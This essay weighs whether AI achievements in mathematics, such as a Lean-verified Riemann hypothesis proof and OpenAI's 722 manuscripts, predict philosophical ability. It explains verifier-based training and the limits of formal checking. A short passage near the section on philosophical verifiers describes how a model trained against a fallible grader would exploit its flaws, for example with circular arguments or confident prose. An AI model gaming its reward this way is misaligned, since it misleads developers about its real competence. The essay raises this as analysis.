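# Whether AI success in mathematics predicts success in philosophy

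## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI had released results on hundreds of other open problems. Philosophy has no comparable results. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, concedes that there are "no well-documented instances" of AI systems solving philosophical problems, although he expects them to drive much of the field's research in future.

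Mathematicians and philosophers both work mainly by thinking, so it seems natural to expect an AI that excels at mathematics to be good at philosophy too. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what made AI's successes in mathematics possible and whether philosophy offers the same conditions.

Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed philosophy journals have already published AI-written articles. But referees often recommend articles whose conclusions they reject, and nobody thinks that publishing an article settles the problem it addresses.

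### What it means for a field to be a priori

Philosophers call a claim a priori if a person can know or justify it by thinking, without observation or experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts "all bachelors are unmarried", which anyone who understands the words can see is true, with "it is raining outside", which someone has to check by looking. Moser's *A priori* (2011) gives the truths of mathematics as the standard examples. Many philosophical claims also seem to be a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* lists "it is wrong to punish the innocent" as a candidate alongside "2 + 2 = 4".

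The term "a priori" is looser when applied to a whole field, since some questions in metaphysics depend on physics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog calls philosophy "a mostly a priori domain" and concludes that once an AI system is good at philosophy, it could make progress quickly because it would not have to wait for experiments. This leaves open whether AI would be good at philosophy.

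A priori claims can be wrong, and people discover the errors in very different ways. Someone who adds up a tax return in their head can check the sum with a calculator. Kant held on a priori grounds that every event has a cause, but many physicists now reject this because they think some subatomic events are random. Someone who believes that punishing the innocent is always wrong may come to doubt it by imagining a case in which punishing one innocent person is the only way to stop some evil men from punishing him and many others. Unlike the calculator's result, the imagined case doesn't settle the matter, because people can then argue about whether it really is an exception.

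The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge has little significance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his example, a woman has learnt to judge lengths by eye in inches and, separately, in centimetres. By picturing marks on a page, she can tell that two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart, which is supposed to be a priori knowledge. In the same way, she can tell that they would be further apart than an ant's front and back legs, which is supposed to be empirical knowledge. Defenders of the distinction reply that she could also have reached the first conclusion by converting the units, and that nothing similar would work for the ant. This reply is fair, but it relies on a difference in method, so we still need to compare the methods of mathematics and philosophy.

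Mathematics and philosophy overlap in at least three ways. First, both contain proofs. When Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) carried the philosopher Dan Kaufman's attack on colleagues who treat philosophy as a search for truths, one reader objected that logic and parts of metaphysics "are about proving things". Second, both rely on intuition, meaning a judgement that seems right before anyone has argued for it. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians react to the "smell" of a proof well before they have checked its steps. Third, both clarify concepts. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes the usual procedure in philosophy, in which someone proposes an analysis, such as "the right act is the one that maximises net pleasure", tries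 it on particular cases, and revises either the analysis or the intuitions about the cases until the two fit. Mathematicians do something similar when a counterexample makes them change a definition.

The differences concern checking, formality and agreement, and they are connected. Mathematicians accept nearly the same axioms and rules of inference, and in principle anyone can insist that an author spell out an argument until each step is a plain application of those rules. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for arithmetic, contradict one another. This claim was far from what mathematicians believe, but critics found a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson accepted the flaw and withdrew the claim. It is hard to think of a philosopher who has given up such a radical position because of one faulty step.

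Kaufman thinks credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject. Another reader on Leiter Reports called this a selection effect, because questions such as whether matter consists of atoms were once philosophical and left the field as people learnt how to answer them. They can both be right. If solved questions leave the field, the ones that remain will be those nobody yet has a method for answering, and an AI system would have to demonstrate its ability on those.

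### Three abilities

"Good at philosophy" can mean at least three things. A person may be good at judging arguments, which means telling damaging objections from harmless ones. They may be good at coming up with new arguments or distinctions. Or they may tend to reach correct conclusions, for instance about whether people have free will.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people find it easier to agree on the quality of an argument than on the truth of a conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and Bob objects that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can disagree about the theory and still agree that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice had not considered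 it, and nearly irrelevant if she had limited her claim to finite cases.

Judging philosophy is also easier than producing it. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, a reader can recognise that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good without being able to write at his level. But a system that generates ten thousand objections may produce a brilliant one without being able to identify it. Skill in argument also does not guarantee true conclusions. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, in which case a thinker who started from false premises would end up with a consistent but false theory. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might argue equally well, though at most one of them can be right. Conversely, a language model could state a correct moral view just because most of the people who wrote its training text held it.

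In mathematics, a proof that passes a single check is a new argument with a true conclusion. But if a separate program did the checking, finding the proof is weak evidence that the system can judge arguments for itself, as it would have to in philosophy.

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks that advanced AI systems will probably acquire the capability eventually, and that we should therefore worry more about the disposition. So a system that does poorly on a philosophical test may have been capable of doing better.

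### Checkable and conceptual questions

A question is checkable if people can test a proposed answer by an accepted procedure that takes far less work than finding the answer. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. For a conjecture, people check a proof, since a bare "yes" would be of very little use. A verifier is a program or procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, like the multiplication above.

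Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer to compare with and no accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress on it by argument. Whether humans have free will is an example. Some questions are neither conceptual nor easily checkable. For instance, "Is this the best move?" in a complicated chess position has a definite answer, but checking it may be as hard as finding it. The same subject can also contain both conceptual and checkable questions. Whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself is checkable, while which requirements the system ought to meet is conceptual.

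Checking an argument can establish that it is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, or sound, meaning that its premises are also true. "All primes are odd; 2 is a prime; therefore 2 is odd" is valid but unsound, because the first premise is false. "All primes are greater than 1; 2 is a prime; therefore 2 is greater than 1" is both valid and sound.

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which checked the Riemann proof, is an example. Someone first has to formalise the claim or argument, which means restating it in a language with exact rules. "Everyone loves someone" becomes either ∀x∃y L(x,y), where each person may love a different person, or ∃y∀x L(x,y), where everyone loves the same one. The English sentence is ambiguous, so the formaliser has to choose. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising an ordinary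 written proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it, although AI systems are now taking over much of the work.

Philosophers can use these tools as well. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system for philosophy whose prototype uses Lean to check formalised arguments. As an example of its intended use, *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a laboratory deciding how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. Lean can reject an argument about this decision if its conclusion does not follow, but it cannot check whether the premises about responsibility and justified delegation are true, and the laboratory's managers are likely to disagree about those premises. Mathematicians rarely face this difficulty, because they already agree on the axioms and need only a valid derivation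 from them.

How much of philosophy can be checked is disputed. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, gives "Is argument A valid?" and "Is principle P compatible with judgment J?" as examples of philosophical questions that have answers, and suggests that most philosophical solutions are conditional, stating what follows if you accept certain assumptions. On that view, AI could settle a good deal of philosophy, but not whether to accept the assumptions. Strohmaier names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics as the most promising areas.

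### How far a success should move an estimate

An observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable on the first than on the second. The likelihood ratio is one probability divided by the other. To update, multiply the odds held before the observation by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | G) ÷ P(observation | V)

The general-reasoning hypothesis (G) is that one broad ability to reason drives success in both mathematics and philosophy. In its favor, Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution never selected humans for true philosophical beliefs, yet a general capacity for reasoning seems to have given us some anyway. The verifier hypothesis (V) is that AI succeeds in mathematics because a program can mark answers right or wrong, which lets developers train systems on those answers and lets a system make many attempts and keep one that passes.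 Cooper and colleagues similarly guess that training in mathematics and coding does not carry over to conceptual questions. Williamson and the researcher Wei Dai disagree on a related question, whether philosophy's methods differ in kind from those of the sciences.

The hypotheses are simplified, and the truth may be a mixture of them, since training against verifiers could build a general ability. They are still distinct enough to show how the arithmetic works. The numbers below are invented.

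Suppose that G and V start out equally likely, and that a great mathematical success had a probability of 0.9 on G and 0.8 on V. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the success raises the probability of G from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that the success came in a task without a verifier, such as drawing a new distinction that philosophers adopt on its merits, and had a probability of 0.6 on G and 0.2 on V. The ratio is then 3, and the probability of G rises from 50% to 75%. The mathematical success is far more spectacular but much weaker evidence for G, because it was almost as probable on V as on G.

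Failure in mathematics would have been more informative. With the same numbers, failure had a probability of 0.1 if G is true and 0.2 if V is true, so it would have lowered the probability of G to 33%.

Ten independent successes with likelihood ratios of 1.125 each would raise the probability of G to 76%, but AI's hundreds of solutions are far from independent. They come from similar systems with similar training, and anyone who has seen a system prove a few hard theorems should expect more of the same on either hypothesis. The later results therefore have ratios close to 1.

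G would not guarantee philosophical competence. If a system had a 70% chance of becoming good at philosophy if G is true and a 20% chance if V is true, the overall chance would start at 45%. The mathematical success would raise it to about 46%, and the success without a verifier would raise it to 57.5%. Anyone who thinks the mathematical success should change the estimate a lot must either argue that it was improbable under V or offer evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

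The lack of recorded AI successes in philosophy calls for the same caution. Strohmaier says that attempts to apply the newest AI methods to philosophy are still rare, and there is no agreed way to document a solution to a conceptual question. We should therefore expect few or no recorded successes whether G or V is true.

Who decides that a success has occurred also matters. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophers for three years. As the philosophers came to recognise the formal competence of AI systems, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning what matters in their subject or unfairly raising the standard, and a sample of 16 is too small to show much about the profession. But if the standard rises after each success, no success can ever count,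 which is a good reason to set the standard beforehand.

The ten cases below were chosen because each bears on whether success depended on having an easy way to check the answer. Two cover recent AI mathematics, five come from the history and practice of mathematics and philosophy, two are direct tests of AI on philosophical work, and one is a proposal that relies on the inference from success in mathematics to success in philosophy.

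## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the role of checkable answers

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

In the eighteenth century Euler showed that the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, as Maier (2026) states it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

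The zeros matter because they determine how far the number of primes differs from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard estimate, which gives a number near n a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, predicts about 78,627, or about 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at any x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π, which is about 550 at one million. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann expected, and that few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. They still wanted a proof that covered every zero.

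### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the work took about six weeks, from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that is zero many times over at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so this limits the number of points. The difficulty of defining "zero many times over" for whole numbers had been an obstacle to a similar proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

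Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude took the lead from there. The pair wanted to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros by chaining operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of about √X steps for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

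So the proof is evidence about an expert and an AI system working together. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes drew a contrast between Alpöge's long, guided collaboration and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. But Claude also supplied ideas that a specialist found astonishing, in areas where he could not easily have supplied them himself.

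Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it only as Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody could read that much, so trust in the proof depended on the software that checked it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities made four checks. They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a correct formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools were used to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement. Finally, every step was run through several proof checkers, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result if set theory is consistent.

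Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements on which the results depend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Such a drastic rewrite would normally risk introducing mistakes, but anyone with Lean can check whether the shorter proof still works.

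Another proposed proof shows how much difference this makes. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. The proof Alpöge announced was much longer, but strangers had established in a day that it was correct, although none of them understood it.

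### How a verifier trains a model

Easy checking also helps developers train systems that can find proofs. AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, but the basic method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is well known. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, then adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that pass more likely.

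Suppose the problem is "How many primes are there below 30?" The model writes several solutions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A verifier compares each final number with the stored answer, 10, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then works out how each solution did relative to the others. In group relative policy optimisation, a version of the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, this relative score is the advantage:

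A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for solution i. If the model answers 9, 10, 11 and 9, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4) = 0.433. The correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The program changes the model's weights to make the words of the correct solution more probable and the words of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It usually limits the size of each change so that one lucky answer cannot distort the model. It then repeats the process many times with other problems.

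If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

A verifier that checks only the final number can also reward bad reasoning. Someone who counts 1 as a prime and leaves out 2 will still get the correct answer of ten primes below 30. Lean removes this weakness for proofs. The model receives a formal statement and writes a formal proof, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts every step and 0 if it rejects any.

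Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 that this could work on hard problems. Its developers used a language model to translate a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and learnt from the ones that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated problem was usually a definite mathematical statement, so it was still useful for practice. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. While working on a problem, it also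 trained on variations of it.

A verifier remains useful after training, because a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct proof. Without a verifier, someone would have to find the few correct proofs among hundreds of wrong ones. Lean also shows where a proof fails, so a model can repair that step and try again. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic used many AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the same job took 30 hours. Because results could be checked, each agent could build on the others' work without having to trust it.

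This is essential for very long proofs. If each of the 1,484,729 items in Rubinstein's count had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be about 15 mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a million. Philosophical arguments are much shorter, so small errors have less opportunity to accumulate.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to let a, b and c be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³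 + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this mistake in two lines of code. Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Just stating the theorem takes around 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

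The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had already specified what had to be proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Claude could not have proved something easier and called it the Riemann hypothesis.

A written proof may also be wrong even when Lean accepts the formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn their proof into Lean, it found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a correct formal proof, which Lean accepted.

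Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and released both a written paper and Lean code. In one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but does not confirm the paper's argument for it, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this result concerns the worst possible texts and gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary texts go wrong.

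This is only an inconvenience for mathematicians, since they still learn that the theorem is true. It would matter much more in philosophy, where readers usually want the argument itself. If an AI system replaced a philosopher's argument for free will with a better one without saying so, the philosopher would learn something, but not that the original argument worked.

### Success without a formal checker

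Much of AI systems' recent success in mathematics came in ordinary written proofs, which makes the verifier hypothesis look weaker than it would if they could prove things only with Lean. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs leave gaps and rely on shared background knowledge, so no machine can check them mechanically. Mathematicians can check these proofs because they understand them.

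At first, training on checkable answers did not seem to teach models to justify their answers. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks and most earned less than 5%, although these models did well in contests that require only a number.

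In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They worked in English, within the contest's time limit and without the proof assistant Lean. The olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, said that progress on long written proofs required going beyond training that rewards only what a program can clearly verify.

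DeepSeek published one way of doing this in November 2025. Experts scored a set of written proofs as wrong, partly right or right, and DeepSeek trained a grader model to predict their scores. Another model checked whether the faults the grader reported were real. The grader was fallible and worked in ordinary language, but it did much of the job that Lean did for AlphaProof. DeepSeek used it to reward a model for writing good proofs, and the resulting system also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems.

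By 2026 AI systems were doing the same in research. Buzzard reports that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and Quanta Magazine says that about a third of the results had formal proofs. The code sometimes covered only part of a paper, and for around 38 of 290 theorems it did not even state the main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

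OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all because of a sign error and all without Lean code. Three out of about 400 manuscripts without Lean code is a low rate, though readers may not yet have checked the rest carefully. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who together have a great deal of experience with Lean, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

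Some of these results were easy to check without Lean. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, which Claude found in July 2026. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map satisfies a certain condition on its derivatives, then another polynomial map reverses it. A computer algebra program can check the counterexample by calculating the derivatives and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

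The written proofs are better evidence for a general ability to reason. But a model that writes proofs without Lean code may still have trained on millions of problems with stored answers, and OpenAI has not said enough about its training to rule this out. Mathematicians also agree closely about which written proofs are correct, so even a grader like DeepSeek's had a clear standard to apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success with written proofs had a probability of 0.7 if the general-reasoning hypothesis is true and 0.5 if the verifier hypothesis is true. That success would raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 58%, compared with 53% for the mathematical success in the earlier example.

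The shock at the Riemann proof should not change these numbers much. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier the forecast on Metaculus was for a solution in about 2035, and that Claude had put the chance of one within 40 days at 0.05%. The forecasters had underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics, which is consistent with either hypothesis.

### What could do the verifier's job in philosophy

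The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the proof a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, but he said only that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Whether it extends to philosophy depends partly on how developers could score philosophical answers.

Lean could serve as a checker for philosophy, since it can confirm that a formalised argument is valid. But a system rewarded only for validity could get full marks with "God exists; therefore God exists." This trick fails in mathematics because the axioms are fixed and someone else has chosen the statement to prove. A large part of the work in philosophy is finding premises that an opponent has reason to accept.

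Philosophers could score the answers instead. Suppose a model is asked four times whether it can ever be right to punish an innocent person, and it says yes twice and no twice. A utilitarian gives each "yes" a 1 and each "no" a 0, and a Kantian does the reverse. Every answer then has an average score of 0.5, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If only the utilitarian scores the answers, each "yes" has an advantage of +1 and each "no" has an advantage of −1, so the model learns to agree with utilitarians whether or not they are right.

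The graders would do better to score the reasoning. If one of the four answers uses "innocent" in two senses, the utilitarian and the Kantian may both give it a 0 and each of the other three a 1. The faulty answer then has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58 each, so the model learns to avoid a real mistake. This training could improve a system's ability to judge and construct arguments, but it would not teach the system which of the three remaining answers was true.

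Having philosophers score the answers would also be slow. Training on 100,000 questions with eight answers each would require 800,000 scores. At 20 minutes per score, that is about 267,000 hours, or more than 130 years of full-time work for one philosopher. Developers would therefore have to train a model to imitate a smaller number of human scores, as DeepSeek did.

A model trained against such a grader will learn to exploit its mistakes. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to confident prose or fashionable distinctions, the model will produce more of both. In mathematics, developers can catch this by formalising some of the highly rated proofs and checking them in Lean, or by showing them to experts, who will nearly always agree on whether they are correct. In philosophy, developers could only ask more philosophers, who may have the same biases as the grader or disagree with one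 another.

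## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the choice of problems and definitions

Mathematicians do a lot of work that no program checks, such as choosing problems and deciding which concepts to define. Philosophers spend much of their time on similar work, so an AI system's skill at it might predict success in philosophy better than skill at proving theorems. OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how far AI has come with problems that people had already stated, and provides a little evidence about how well it can choose problems and define concepts itself.

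### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the average result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

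Reports differ on whether there were 372 results or 337. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes these as 372 problems, so there are about two manuscripts per problem. Some of the manuscripts make progress on a problem without solving it. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Weinberg gives the figure 337 without explaining it. It may count the problems solved at least in part, since 63% and 27% of 372 add up to about 335 and rounding could explain the difference. The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it received.

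OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model can't have succeeded mainly by trying candidates until one disproved a conjecture.

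People chose the problems, and they may also have supplied ideas for solving them. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the other prompts suggested, for example, combining two particular methods. A person who suggested that would have done part of the creative work. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has asked it to release all the prompts.

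### Choosing what to prove

Mathematical taste is judgement about which problems, definitions and conjectures are worth pursuing. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved, shows why mathematicians value this judgement. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot considered puzzles made of many small constraints. He conjectured that no efficient method can distinguish puzzles where you can satisfy nearly all the constraints at once from puzzles where you can satisfy hardly any.

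Other researchers found that this narrow-sounding claim had many consequences. One concerns the problem of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of such links. If Khot was right, no efficient method can guarantee more, on the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. His claim implies similar limits for many other problems. Researchers learnt a lot by spending more than twenty years working out the consequences of a claim that many of them doubted.

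Nothing in 2002 could have scored Khot's conjecture for importance, and programs still can't do this reliably. According to *About FrontierMath*, the research organisation Epoch AI collected unsolved problems for testing AI systems and relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank them by significance.

People can choose a good question without correctly guessing its answer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. OpenAI's model found the answer, which was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

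### A definition that outlived its theorem

Definitions can matter even more than conjectures. In the ordinary whole numbers, every number breaks down into primes in only one way. For example, 4 × 9 and 6 × 6 look like two different ways to make 36, but both come to 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. Nineteenth-century mathematicians who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem needed larger systems of numbers, and there this can fail. Take the numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system

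6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of the four factors breaks down any further. To see this, give each number the size a² + 5b². When you multiply two numbers, their sizes multiply too. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so breaking one of them down would require a number of size 2 or 3, and a² + 5b² is never 2 or 3.

Ernst Kummer's response in the 1840s was to treat the real primes as missing, as if someone had never heard of 2 and 3 and was puzzled that 4 × 9 equals 6 × 6. He called the missing primes "ideal numbers". In 1871 Richard Dedekind replaced them with sets called ideals. An ideal is a set of numbers that you cannot leave by adding or subtracting its members, or by multiplying a member by any number in the system. All the multiples of 2 form an ideal, and so do these three sets:

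- P contains every a + b√−5 for which a − b is even.
- Q contains every a + b√−5 for which a − b is divisible by 3.
- R contains every a + b√−5 for which a + b is divisible by 3.

None of the three consists of the multiples of a single number, which is why the primes had seemed to be missing. The product of two ideals consists of every product of a member of one and a member of the other, along with all sums of these products. The multiples of 2 are P × P, those of 3 are Q × R, those of 1 + √−5 are P × Q, and those of 1 − √−5 are P × R. Both ways of writing 6 therefore give P × P × Q × R, and factorisation is unique again.

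Kummer used his ideal numbers to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof covered all exponents and made Kummer's result redundant, but algebra students still learn what an ideal is. Lean can confirm that factorisation into prime ideals is unique, but only after someone has thought to define ideals.

Definitions also affect everyone who builds on them. Buzzard notes on his blog Xena that even stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 extra lines of Lean because the standard library lacks some of the necessary concepts. An awkward definition in those lines could cause trouble for years. This may be one reason Avigad and colleagues fear that a rush to formalise all of mathematics would do lasting damage.

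### What Thurston thought mathematicians were for

Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it explains a result or merely establishes it. For example, one proof of the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2 checks that the formula holds for n = 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. This proof is valid, but you need to have the formula already, and the proof doesn't show where it came from. Another proof writes the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Most people prefer the second proof because they could have found the formula that way.

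The geometer William Thurston thought this preference reflected the purpose of the subject. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) he argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing so. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted a proof they could understand.

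Thurston had a better example from his own career. In the 1970s he solved many of the main problems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the area and advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good work remained, but he had given people answers without the way of thinking that produced them. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into passing on his methods, and that area grew.

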